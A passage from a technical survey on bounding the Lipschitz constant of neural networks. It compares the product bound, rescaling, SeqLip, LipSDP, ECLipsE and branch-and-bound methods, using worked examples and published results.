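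Such a method gives the same number for every choice of biases. For this number to be a valid upper bound each time, it has to be at least the worst-bias constant. The same is true of the product bound, its rescaled versions, the averaged bound and the absolute-value bound. For the 100-neuron network whose output is always zero, no valid bound computed from the weights and the range of slopes can be below 50. One can write the tightness ratio as a product of two factors,

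Lip(f) / product bound = ( Lip(f) / worst-bias constant ) · ( worst-bias constant / product bound ),

and better use of the weights and slopes can recover only the second.

For some networks the first factor is 1, meaning that the true constant equals the worst-bias constant. In a network with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, for example, this is because every activation pattern typically occurs whatever the biases are. Biases can typically lower the constant only if a layer has more neurons than inputs or the network has more than one hidden layer.

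Using the biases requires finding which activation patterns occur. A linear program can check whether a given pattern occurs, including the one with all neurons on. The search over inputs and slopes in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* covers all patterns at once, and its result depends on the biases.

The difficulty is the number of patterns, although fixed biases rule out most of them when there are few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur for any given biases. Without biases, all the lines pass through the origin and there are at most 200 regions. Dirksen and colleagues cite an upper limit of (eN/(d + 1))^(L(d+1)) patterns for a network with d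 inputs and L hidden layers of N neurons. The exponent grows with the number of inputs, so for images this limit is far too large for the patterns to be checked one by one.

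## Measuring the gap in a given network

The true Lipschitz constant of a trained network is usually unknown, but it is at most the product bound and at least the Jacobian norm at any input where the network is differentiable, both of which can be computed. The measured ratio is the largest Jacobian norm found in a search over inputs, divided by the product bound. It never exceeds the tightness ratio, so a measured ratio close to 1 proves that the bound is tight. A small measured ratio is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed inputs where the Jacobian norm is larger.

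### Lower bounds from Jacobians

Power iteration can compute the Jacobian norm at an input without writing out the Jacobian. It needs only products of the Jacobian and its transpose with vectors, which automatic differentiation supplies. Stopping the iteration early may underestimate the norm, but the result is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The input must not lie exactly where a ReLU switches. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give the example

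f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The first two terms add up to x₂ − x₁, so the gradient is (−1, 1) or (1, 0), and the true constant is √2. At the input (1, 1), the first two neurons receive zero. Most software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns the gradient (2, −1) there, whose length, √5, exceeds the true constant. A small random change to the input almost surely avoids the problem. Alternatively, the quotient ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ is a valid lower bound for any two distinct inputs. However, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that such quotients gave worse estimates than Jacobian norms. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

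The simplest search computes the norm of the Jacobian at many inputs and keeps the largest. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, one can also adjust each input by gradient ascent on the norm, which requires second derivatives. Scaman and Virmaux point out that this ascent fails for ReLU networks, because the norm is constant within each linear region and its gradient is therefore zero. They instead use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. Gradient ascent is also possible on the ratio of output distance to input distance for a pair of inputs, since that ratio changes as the inputs move.

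All these searches can miss the maximum by a wide margin. Consider a network with ten inputs that computes the sum over i of

ReLU(xᵢ + 0.001) − ReLU(0.001 − xᵢ).

The example network's slope in each coordinate is 2 if |xᵢ| is below 0.001 and 1 if it is above. Near the origin the gradient has length 2√10 ≈ 6.3, which equals the product bound √2 · √20. At a typical input the length is √10 ≈ 3.2. A random point of the cube from −10 to 10 has all ten coordinates in the steep interval with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so random sampling would suggest that the bound is nearly twice the true Lipschitz constant, although the network attains it. It therefore helps to add deliberately chosen inputs, such as one that turns on all the neurons, as the origin does here.

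For a stricter test of a search method, one needs networks whose constant is known in advance. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, build them from matrices of the form

W_l = O_l S_l O_(l−1)ᵀ,

where each O is orthogonal and each S is diagonal with its largest entry first. The first column of O_l is then both the top output direction of W_l and the top input direction of W_(l+1), so the layers align. Reversing the signs of some rows of O_l removes all negative entries from that column, and ReLU then leaves it unchanged. Without biases, such a network attains its product bound, which Piat and colleagues set to 1.

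In tests by Piat and colleagues, random search did worse as the number of inputs grew, but depth made no difference. They also tested SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refinement of the product bound, which maximises over the slopes of each hidden layer separately. SeqLip gives an upper bound when solved exactly, but with a greedy optimiser it often returned a wrong value, which on these networks is always too low. Piat and colleagues warn that the networks are unusually easy, so a method's failure on them is more informative than its success. Tests on these networks also can't show whether an upper bound is tight in general, because even the product bound is exact on them.

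### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux prove NP-hardness with a very simple network. It has one hidden layer, no biases, and output weights that all equal 1:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors aₖ whose neurons are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every subset of neurons is on at some input, so the true constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors.

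The vectors a₁ = (3, 0) and a₂ = (−1, 2) have lengths 3 and 2.24, and their sum (2, 2) has length 2.83. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these, 3. The product bound is 3.26 · √2 ≈ 4.61, so the tightness ratio is 3/4.61 ≈ 0.65.

A set of n vectors has 2ⁿ subsets. If σₖ is 1 when neuron k is on and 0 when it is off, the squared length of a subset's sum is a convex quadratic function of the σₖ, so its maximum over the cube 0 ≤ σₖ ≤ 1 lies at a corner. Maximising such functions over a cube is NP-hard, and a fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would solve this problem.

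Every activation pattern occurs in this network, so choosing the best one is hard even without having to determine which patterns are possible. But the proof needs as many input dimensions as neurons. For one hidden layer and a fixed input dimension, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with the width, so one can in principle check them all.

### Branching over activation patterns

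The most direct approach computes the Jacobian norm for every combination of slopes 0 and 1 and takes the largest, which for ReLU is the worst-bias constant. Pintore and Després (2024) note in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. An exact method must also exclude combinations that no input produces, and to be practical it must avoid examining most of the rest.

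Branch and bound does both by cutting the input space into regions. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends an earlier method of this kind, LipBaB, from ReLU to any continuous activation function made of linear pieces. This includes leaky ReLU, learned splines, max-pooling and functions that sort neurons within groups, such as GroupSort and its two-neuron version MaxMin. Smooth functions such as tanh are outside its scope. The algorithm works as follows:

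1. Start with a single region, the whole input space or any part of it with flat sides.
2. In each region, find the neurons whose slope is not yet fixed. If there are none, the network is linear there, and one matrix norm gives the exact constant of the region.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound. For ReLU, let each undecided slope be anything from 0 to 1, multiply the matrices with these intervals, replace every entry of the result by its largest possible absolute value, and take the norm.
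4. Split the region with the largest upper bound at an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. The network is linear up to that neuron, so the neuron switches along a flat cut through the region. Drop any part that is empty.
5. Discard every region whose upper bound is no larger than the best exact value so far. Stop when no region is left.

The bound in the third step holds for the same reason as the absolute-value bound. For a sorting function, the fourth step makes one part for each possible order of the group, so MaxMin has two parts.

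The network with a₁ = (3, 0) and a₂ = (−1, 2) shows how the method saves work:

| Region | First entry of gradient | Second entry | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole plane | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 3.61 |
| first neuron off | −1 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 2.24 |
| first neuron on | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 3.61 |
| both on | 2 | 2 | 2.83 (exact) |
| only the first on | 3 | 0 | 3 (exact) |

After the first split, the algorithm splits the region where the first neuron is on, because that region has the larger upper bound. This gives the exact value 3. The region where the first neuron is off has an upper bound of 2.24, so the algorithm discards it without another split.

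Stopping early also gives a useful result, since the best exact value and the largest remaining upper bound enclose the true constant. As a check, Splittgerber ran the program on four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper and obtained the same constants to more than ten decimals. The main experiments use small networks trained on tables of measurements, on a desktop computer. The table lists the runs that finished, with the widths of all layers from input to output:

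| Data | Widths | Activation | True constant | Product bound | Tightness ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 14.27 | 0.79 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 10.41 | 0.43 | 6 min |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 5.86 | 0.30 | 37 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 3.78 | 0.74 | 2 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 6.10 | 0.69 | 6 min |
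| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 30,848 | 0.35 | 11 h |

The run for the wider wine network with ReLU had not finished after 12 hours, and the run for the bike-sharing network with MaxMin had not finished after 24. Run time depends on the data as well as on network size, probably because some tasks lead to networks with many more linear regions. The table has only one network per row, so it can't show which activation function gives tighter bounds. ReLU has the higher ratio on the abalone data, while MaxMin has the higher ratio on the wine data.

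Splittgerber also trained small networks to compute |x|, with 20 random starts for each activation function. The ReLU networks had an average Lipschitz constant of 1.15 and an average product bound of 3.12. With GroupSort, the averages were 1.01 and 1.62. Some of the gap for ReLU is unavoidable, because Huster and colleagues had shown that a ReLU network can't represent |x| if its product bound is below 2.

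Comparison with the exact constants also revealed errors in other software's results. On the bike-sharing network with ReLU, the semidefinite method LipSDP returned 5,895, about half the true constant, because the solver had not converged properly. On the small wine network with ReLU, one variant returned 1.30, although the true constant is 1.74. A good lower bound is enough to detect an upper bound that is too low, so it's worth computing one even when only an upper bound is needed.

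Restricting the inputs makes the computation faster. For the wider wine network with MaxMin, the constant over a cube of side 0.2 around the origin is 3.32, and computing it took 5 seconds instead of 6 minutes. Over a cube of side 2, the constant equals the global value of 4.23.

### How the gap grows with depth

For larger networks, measured gaps depend on lower bounds from a search. These are most reliable when there are few inputs. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer to fit a random smooth function, and searched the plane on a fine grid:

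| Layers | Grid search | Product bound | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 33.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 7.10 | 134 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 295 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 19,248 | 0.0009 |

The gap corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per hidden layer. This is less than the factor of π that Scaman and Virmaux derived for layers with random, unaligned top directions, but it still multiplies to more than 1,000 in the deepest network. Other searches can be unreliable even with just two inputs. In the same experiment, simulated annealing found only 5.77 for the ten-layer network, a third of the grid value.

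Only annealing was feasible for convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. With four layers, the product bound was 174 and the largest Jacobian norm found was 25.5. With ten layers, they were 4.5 million and 108. The true constants may be much larger than the norms found, but incomplete searches seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Measurements like these gave the product bound its bad reputation. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues called it scalable and general but said that it "yields trivial bounds". Kuang and colleagues trace two often-repeated sizes of the gap to earlier papers, a factor of about 100 to a 2018 paper by Huan Zhang and colleagues and a factor of more than 10²⁰ to the 2019 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues. Depth alone can produce a gap as large as the second. If each hidden layer multiplies the gap by 2, then 67 layers produce a gap of more than 10²⁰.

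### Networks with random weights

We can say more about the true constant before training, because the weights then come from a known distribution. Geuchen and colleagues study ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and one output. The weights are Gaussian, with the same standard deviations as in Dirksen and colleagues' work.

With one hidden layer, the true constant is again of order √d. Geuchen and colleagues prove that with high probability it lies between

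√d / (4√2) and C·√d,

where C is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the network. Since the product bound of a wide network is about √(2N), the lower limit guarantees a tightness ratio of at least about ⅛·√(d/N). For 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, this is only about 0.01.

For deeper networks, the lower limit is √d/4 if the biases have symmetric distributions and N is at least a constant times dL². The upper limit is

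C · (3√2)^L · √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) · √d.

At a fixed depth, the ratio between the two bounds grows only logarithmically with the width, but it grows exponentially with the depth because of the factor (3√2)^L.

The exponential factor comes from the method of proof. Geuchen and colleagues first hold the hidden layers fixed and multiply their norms, as in the product bound, and then use the randomness of the output weights. The hidden layers can reach only a small part of N-dimensional space, so a random row of output weights is unlikely to point in a direction within that part. This replaces the output layer's factor of √N with roughly √(d·ln(N/d)) but does not reduce the looseness between hidden layers. Later estimates by Dirksen and colleagues grow with at most the square root of the depth, which suggests that nearly all of the exponential factor is looseness.

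In random networks with one hidden layer, two estimates that take little computation also have the right order of magnitude. Geuchen and colleagues show that the linear-network norm is within a constant factor of the true constant with high probability. A result they cite implies that the gradient at any fixed input is also of order √d, so computing one Jacobian is enough to estimate the order of magnitude. Neither estimate is reliable for every choice of weights. With two inputs and three hidden neurons, the true constant can exceed the linear-network norm by any factor.

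### What training does to the two bounds

Training makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. They tracked the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm over the training set, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. At width 256, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 during training and the product bound by 66. At width 65,536, the factors were 40 and 10. By these figures, the ratio of the product bound to the lower bound hardly changed in the narrow network and fell to about a quarter of its initial value in the wide one, although Khromov and Singh describe the two bounds as drifting apart.

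They also varied the width and found double descent in both bounds, meaning that each bound peaks near the width where the network can just fit its training data and falls again for wider networks. An increase in the product bound can therefore reflect a real increase in steepness, even when the bound is far too large.

For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 10⁴⁰ times the lower bound, compared with about 10²⁷ times before training. The lower bound was computed from 200,000 of the 1.2 million training images, because computing the Jacobian norm for all of them would take almost as long as a whole training run. For vision transformers, Khromov and Singh give only lower bounds, since the attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

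They argue that the lower bound is close to the largest Jacobian norm on and near realistic inputs. In a toy problem with two inputs, the largest norm was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the square from −5 to 5, while the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundary between classes, where there were also training points. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest norms and computed the norm at a million mixtures of them. The norms increased by less than a factor of 2.

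This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but the true constant also covers inputs that look nothing like images, and the network may be steeper on some of them. Only an extraordinarily steep region would change the conclusion when the gap is 40 orders of magnitude, but a gap of a factor of 3 or 4 could arise entirely because the search missed the steepest inputs.

### Judging a measured ratio

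To find out why a measured ratio is small, one can split it into three factors. Let m be the largest Jacobian norm found, U an upper bound that uses only the weights and the range of slopes, such as the averaged bound or a semidefinite bound, and P the product bound. Then

m / P = (m / Lip(f)) · (Lip(f) / U) · (U / P).

The last factor measures misalignment that no choice of slopes can repair. The middle one measures the effect of activation patterns that don't occur, together with any slack in U. The first measures how much the search missed. The true constant is usually unknown, so one has to narrow the factors down step by step:

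1. **Misalignment.** Run the linear-network test first. If the layers align, misalignment contributes nothing. Otherwise compute U. The tightness ratio can't be larger than U/P, whatever the biases are.
2. **Activation patterns.** Search over on-off patterns directly, for instance by switching one neuron at a time as long as the Jacobian norm grows, without asking whether any input produces the pattern. If the result is larger than m, use a linear program to check whether the pattern occurs. If it does, the first search was incomplete, and the new norm replaces m. If it doesn't, the biases or earlier layers rule out that pattern, although another one may be almost as steep.
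3. **Search.** Run branch and bound for as long as is practical, which can raise m and lower the upper limit. In a network with one hidden layer and linearly independent rows in the first matrix, every pattern occurs, so the whole difference between m and the worst-bias constant comes from the search.

The remainder is unknown, so the result should be reported as an interval from m/P to U/P. Two of the wine networks show why a single ratio isn't enough. For each, Splittgerber computed a lower bound from a grid of five million points, which is only about four values for each of the 11 inputs.

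| | ReLU, 12 neurons per hidden layer | MaxMin, 24 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| product bound P | 5.86 | 6.10 |
| semidefinite bound U | 1.84 | 4.70 |
| true constant | 1.74 | 4.23 |
| largest norm on the grid, m | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| misalignment, U / P | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| patterns and slack, Lip(f) / U | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| search, m / Lip(f) | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The measured ratios are almost the same, 0.29 for the ReLU network and 0.27 for the MaxMin network. With the semidefinite bound, the ReLU network's tightness ratio must lie between 0.29 and 0.31, so the product bound is certainly loose. The MaxMin network's ratio could lie anywhere between 0.27 and 0.77, and the exact computation gives 0.69.

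## Lowering the bound without changing the network

The product bound is the easiest upper bound to compute from the weights, but rarely the smallest. One can lower it by rescaling the hidden neurons, by examining each activation layer together with the matrices on either side of it, or by semidefinite programming, in increasing order of cost. A network with one input and two hidden neurons can show what each method recovers:

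f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x).

The network f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) has slope 2 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. Suitable biases can turn the first neuron on while the second is off, so the worst-bias constant, the largest over all choices of bias, is 3. The input weights (3, 1) have norm √10 and the output weights (1, −1) have norm √2, which gives a product bound of √20 ≈ 4.47.

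### Searching for the best rescaling

For any positive diagonal matrices C₁, …, C_(L−1) and an activation function with slopes between −1 and 1,

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_L C_(L−1)⁻¹‖ · ‖C_(L−1) W_(L−1) C_(L−2)⁻¹‖ ⋯ ‖C₁W₁‖.

For ReLU, the right-hand side is the product bound of an equivalent network. For tanh or sine, it still bounds the original network's Lipschitz constant, because CDC⁻¹ = D for every diagonal slope matrix D.

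In the example, dividing the first neuron's input weight by √3 and multiplying its output weight by √3 gives input weights (√3, 1) and output weights (√3, −1). Both norms are 2, so the bound falls from 4.47 to 4. No other rescaling gives a smaller bound.

For nonnegative weights, the Perron vectors give the best factors directly. For weights of mixed sign, finding the best factors requires a search. If the factors are written as cᵢ = exp(tᵢ), the logarithm of the bound is a convex function of the tᵢ, so every local minimum is a global one. The convexity follows from the three-lines theorem of complex analysis, because an imaginary tᵢ only multiplies a neuron by a number of absolute value 1, which changes no norm.

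Let u be the top output direction of one rescaled matrix and v the top input direction of the next. The derivative of the logarithm of the bound with respect to tᵢ is uᵢ² − vᵢ². At a minimum where both directions are unique, |uᵢ| = |vᵢ| for every neuron i. Rescaling can therefore match the sizes of the entries of u and v, but not their signs. In the example, the two directions become (√3, 1)/2 and (√3, −1)/2, whose second entries still have opposite signs.

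Kuang and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier whose product bound is 26.78. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, so there are 200 factors to choose. A standard quasi-Newton optimiser, started with all factors equal to 1, took 31 seconds to lower the bound to 21.94. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method described below, took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to reach 17.88. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. They also report that the difference between the two bounds nearly vanishes for some other networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimiser.

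Comparing the bounds is more informative than comparing the times, which depend heavily on the solver. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) needed only 7.8 seconds for a five-layer network that also had 100 neurons per hidden layer. The number of inputs has little effect on the time, since the method uses the first matrix only through the 100-by-100 product W₁W₁ᵀ.

### SeqLip and the factor 1/π

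To do better than rescaling, a method must use the activation function. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, does this one hidden layer at a time. For three matrices, write the middle one as its singular value decomposition W₂ = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ and give half of S₂ to each side:

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ = (W₃D₂U₂√S₂) · (√S₂V₂ᵀD₁W₁).

Each bracket contains only one slope matrix. SeqLip maximises the norm of each bracket over all slopes between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results. This is an upper bound because the slopes that maximise one bracket's norm may not be compatible with those that maximise the other's. With only two weight matrices there is a single bracket, so SeqLip equals the worst-bias constant, which is 3 in the example.

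The possible reduction in the bound is easiest to calculate when each matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Each hidden layer then multiplies the bound by the largest value of |Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ|, where u is the output direction of the previous matrix and v is the input direction that the next matrix stretches.

For independent random directions in a wide layer, this is Scaman and Virmaux's factor of 1/π, which is half of Σ|uᵢvᵢ|. The entries of u and v behave like independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. Each |uᵢ| and |vᵢ| therefore averages about √(2/π)/√n, so each product |uᵢvᵢ| averages about 2/(πn), and the n products sum to about 2/π.

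Rescaling alone removes a factor of 1.57 from the excess of 3.14 per layer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest value of ‖Cu‖ · ‖C⁻¹v‖ is Σ|uᵢvᵢ|, which is 2/π for random directions. Removing the remaining factor of 2 requires using the fact that ReLU's slopes are never negative.

Other singular values reduce the gain. Suppose that the second singular value of each matrix is at most r times the first, and let a be the largest |Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ|. For a hidden layer between two inner matrices, separating the top directions from the rest shows that the layer's factor is at most

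√(a² + 2r + r²).

With a = 1/π, this is below 1 only if r is less than about 0.38. For larger r, SeqLip may still improve the bound, but the calculation no longer guarantees it.

SeqLip gives a guaranteed bound only if it finds the maximum for every hidden layer. The greedy search that makes it practical can miss a maximum and return a value below the true Lipschitz constant, as it often did in Piat and colleagues' tests. Xu and Sivaranjani left SeqLip out of their comparisons for this reason. Discarding the smaller singular values to save time also removes the guarantee. Replacing each maximum with an upper bound restores it. For a bracket of the form BDA, one such bound is the average ½(‖BA‖ + ‖B‖ · ‖A‖), which requires computing only three norms.

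*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the same idea loop transformation and places it between the product bound and LipSDP. The transformation splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. When the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1 and all neurons use the same linear part, the best choice is t/2, which gives the averaged bound.

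### One inequality per neuron

Semidefinite methods describe the activation function by an inequality that holds for any two inputs. Let v be the difference between the numbers a neuron receives for the two inputs, and x the difference between its outputs. If its slopes lie between 0 and 1, then x lies between 0 and v, so

x(v − x) ≥ 0.

For slopes between α and β, the inequality is (x − αv)(βv − x) ≥ 0. The bias does not appear because it cancels in v.

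One can multiply these inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them to prove a bound. In the example, let h be the difference between two inputs. The neurons receive differences of 3h and h, and the output changes by x₁ − x₂. Expanding both sides confirms that

9h² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁(3h − x₁) + 6x₂(h − x₂) + (3h − x₁ − x₂)² + 4x₂².

The first two terms on the right are multiples of the slope inequality and the other two are squares, so the right side is never negative. The output therefore never changes by more than 3|h|, which makes 3 an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound equals the worst-bias constant and is lower than 4, the best rescaled product.

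LipSDP searches for such an identity in networks of any size. Let x₀ be the difference between the inputs, x_l the difference between the outputs of hidden layer l, and v_l = W_l x_(l−1). The method looks for the smallest K and nonnegative multipliers λ for which

K²‖x₀‖² − ‖W_L x_(L−1)‖² − 2 Σ λ_(l,i) x_(l,i) (v_(l,i) − x_(l,i)) ≥ 0

holds for all vectors x₀, …, x_(L−1), where the sum runs over all hidden neurons. For differences that the network can produce, the sum is nonnegative, so the network stretches no distance by more than K.

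The left side is a quadratic form in all the vectors together, so it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Since K² and the multipliers enter this matrix linearly, finding the smallest K is a convex problem. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, which gives 984 rows for the digit classifier.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. LipSDP-Network also couples pairs of neurons, and it is not valid. It assumes that xᵢ − xⱼ lies between 0 and vᵢ − vⱼ for two neurons in the same layer. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, so vᵢ − vⱼ is 0, but only the first output changes, so xᵢ − xⱼ is 1. Patricia Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in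 2021. Xu and Sivaranjani note that the same error invalidates all but one setting of Chordal-LipSDP, a later method that exploits the many zeros in the large matrix.

### Working through the layers in turn

ECLipsE avoids the large matrix by carrying a bound forward from layer to layer. It measures a difference h by hᵀMh, where M is a matrix with positive eigenvalues, and starts from M = I, which gives the ordinary squared length. For a layer with weights W and its multipliers on the diagonal of Λ, adding up the slope inequalities gives

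xᵀΛx ≤ xᵀΛWh ≤ hᵀMh + ¼ xᵀΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛx.

The second inequality comes from completing the square. Moving the last term to the left gives xᵀM′x ≤ hᵀMh, with the new matrix

M′ = Λ − ¼ ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

The measured size of the difference therefore never grows from one layer to the next. At the output, K² is the largest eigenvalue of W_L M⁻¹ W_Lᵀ, where M comes from the last hidden layer. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that choosing all the multipliers together makes this recursion equivalent to LipSDP-Neuron. ECLipsE instead chooses them one layer at a time, solving a small semidefinite program at each layer to find the multipliers that would make K smallest if the network ended after the next weight matrix. This can miss the best overall choice, but every choice that keeps the eigenvalues of each M positive gives a valid bound.

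The recursion can also check the result of a semidefinite solver that has not converged, such as the one that returned half the true constant for a bike-sharing network in Splittgerber's tests. One divides the solver's multipliers for the inequality above by K², doubles them and runs the recursion. If all the M's have positive eigenvalues, the final formula gives a proven bound, apart from rounding error, whatever K the solver returned.

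ECLipsE-Fast removes the semidefinite programs altogether. It uses one multiplier per layer, λ = 2/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. In the example, W₁W₁ᵀ has largest eigenvalue 10, so λ is 0.2. The new matrix M′ has eigenvalue 0.1 in the direction (3, 1) and 0.2 in the perpendicular direction (1, −3). The output weights (1, −1) have squared components 0.4 and 1.6 in these directions, which gives

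K² = 0.4/0.1 + 1.6/0.2 = 12,

and K ≈ 3.46. Using 0.1 in both directions would give K² = 20, the product bound. This also explains why ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the product bound. No eigenvalue of M′ is below 1/s, so the next value of s is at most the current one times the squared norm of the next matrix.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Usman Syed and Bin Hu, gives other closed formulas for the multipliers. One replaces 2/s by 2c/s, with c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast uses c = 1, which may not be the best choice because it ignores the next matrix. In the example, c = 1.4 lowers the bound from 3.46 to 3.24. Another formula, ECLipsE-GC, gives each neuron its own multiplier, 2c divided by the sum of the absolute entries in its row of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. In the example, the two row sums are 12 and 4, and c = 4/3 gives a bound of exactly 3, which equals the best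 semidefinite bound. Syed and Hu stress that it is hard to predict which formula will be best for a given network, but the formulas take so little computation that one can try several and keep the lowest bound.

One can also rescale the neurons before applying a closed formula such as ECLipsE-Fast. For the two-by-two network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 3), ECLipsE-Fast gives 4.54 and LipSDP-Layer gives 3.57 without rescaling, while the spectral-norm bound after rescaling equals the true constant, 3. Both methods use a single multiplier per layer, so their bounds depend on how the neurons are scaled, unlike the bound from LipSDP-Neuron. For f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), rescaling before ECLipsE-Fast lowers the bound from 3.46 to 3.16, and also tuning c lowers it to 3.

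### What the semidefinite methods gain on larger networks

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random ReLU networks with 4 inputs and 1 output. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and rescaled each matrix to a random norm between 0.4 and 1.8. The table gives bounds for networks with 80 neurons per hidden layer, as fractions of the product bound, with run times on a laptop:

| Layers | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
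|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 (0.004 s) | 0.84 (1.4 s) | 0.84 (8.8 s) |
| 20 | 0.88 (0.05 s) | 0.77 (28 s) | 0.76 (303 s) |
| 50 | 0.82 (0.09 s) | 0.67 (82 s) | no result |
| 100 | 0.75 (0.14 s) | 0.56 (157 s) | no result |

LipSDP-Neuron exceeded the 15-minute limit on networks with 30 or more layers. Where it finished, ECLipsE was almost as accurate, even though it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time. For n hidden layers of m neurons, the computation grows like n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE is therefore still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000.

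The reductions are small for such deep networks. ECLipsE's bound is 0.84 of the product bound at 2 layers and still 0.56 at 100. Dirksen and colleagues' results suggest that, for a wide random ReLU network, the ratio of the product bound to the true constant grows by a factor of nearly 3 with each layer. If anything similar holds at 80 neurons, the semidefinite bound removes almost none of the gap in the deepest networks. The semidefinite bound may be far above the worst-bias constant, or that constant may itself be large.

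The same tests include the averaged bound of Combettes and Pesquet, under the name CPLip, where it is listed as the most accurate for small networks. Its values seem to be too low by a factor of two. With two matrices, one of the two terms of the averaged bound is half the product bound, so the averaged bound can't be lower than that. But for 20 neurons, the product bound is 1.020 and the listed averaged bound is 0.469, which is less than half. When doubled, the values agree with LipSDP-Layer to within about 0.2%, apart from rounding. The averaged bound can also be computed much faster than it was in these tests. The run for 20 layers of 20 neurons took 159 seconds, probably because the program added up all 2¹⁹ terms, whereas Combettes and Pesquet's recursion needs only 210 matrix norms.

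### Later versions

Several newer methods reformulate LipSDP and solve it in the new form. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats the layers as successive time steps of a control system. This approach also leads to a layer-by-layer recursion and covers convolutions and pooling. EP-LipSDP, reviewed in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. Optimal solutions of the eigenvalue problem can be converted back into solutions of LipSDP.

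Iterative methods of this kind can return a looser bound than the product bound if they don't run for long enough. LipDiff, an earlier method based on eigenvalues, returned 156 times the product bound for one of Xu and Sivaranjani's 30-layer networks and 2.6 million times for a 50-layer one. It is therefore safer always to compute the product bound as well and keep the smaller number.

Restricting the inputs can also lower the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), also by Xu and Sivaranjani, allows a different range of slopes for every neuron and proves that narrower ranges never give a worse bound. If the inputs come from a small region, one can calculate which values each neuron may receive, and this can narrow its range of slopes. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is always positive and slope 0 if it is always negative. For f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) on the interval from 1 to 2, both slopes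 are 1 and the bound equals the true Lipschitz constant, 2.

Biases enter the calculation because they affect the values that the neurons receive. Xu and Sivaranjani find that the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian as the region shrinks. The amount of computation still grows only linearly with depth. However, the bound holds only inside the chosen region, and it loses most of its advantage over a large region because most neurons can switch there.

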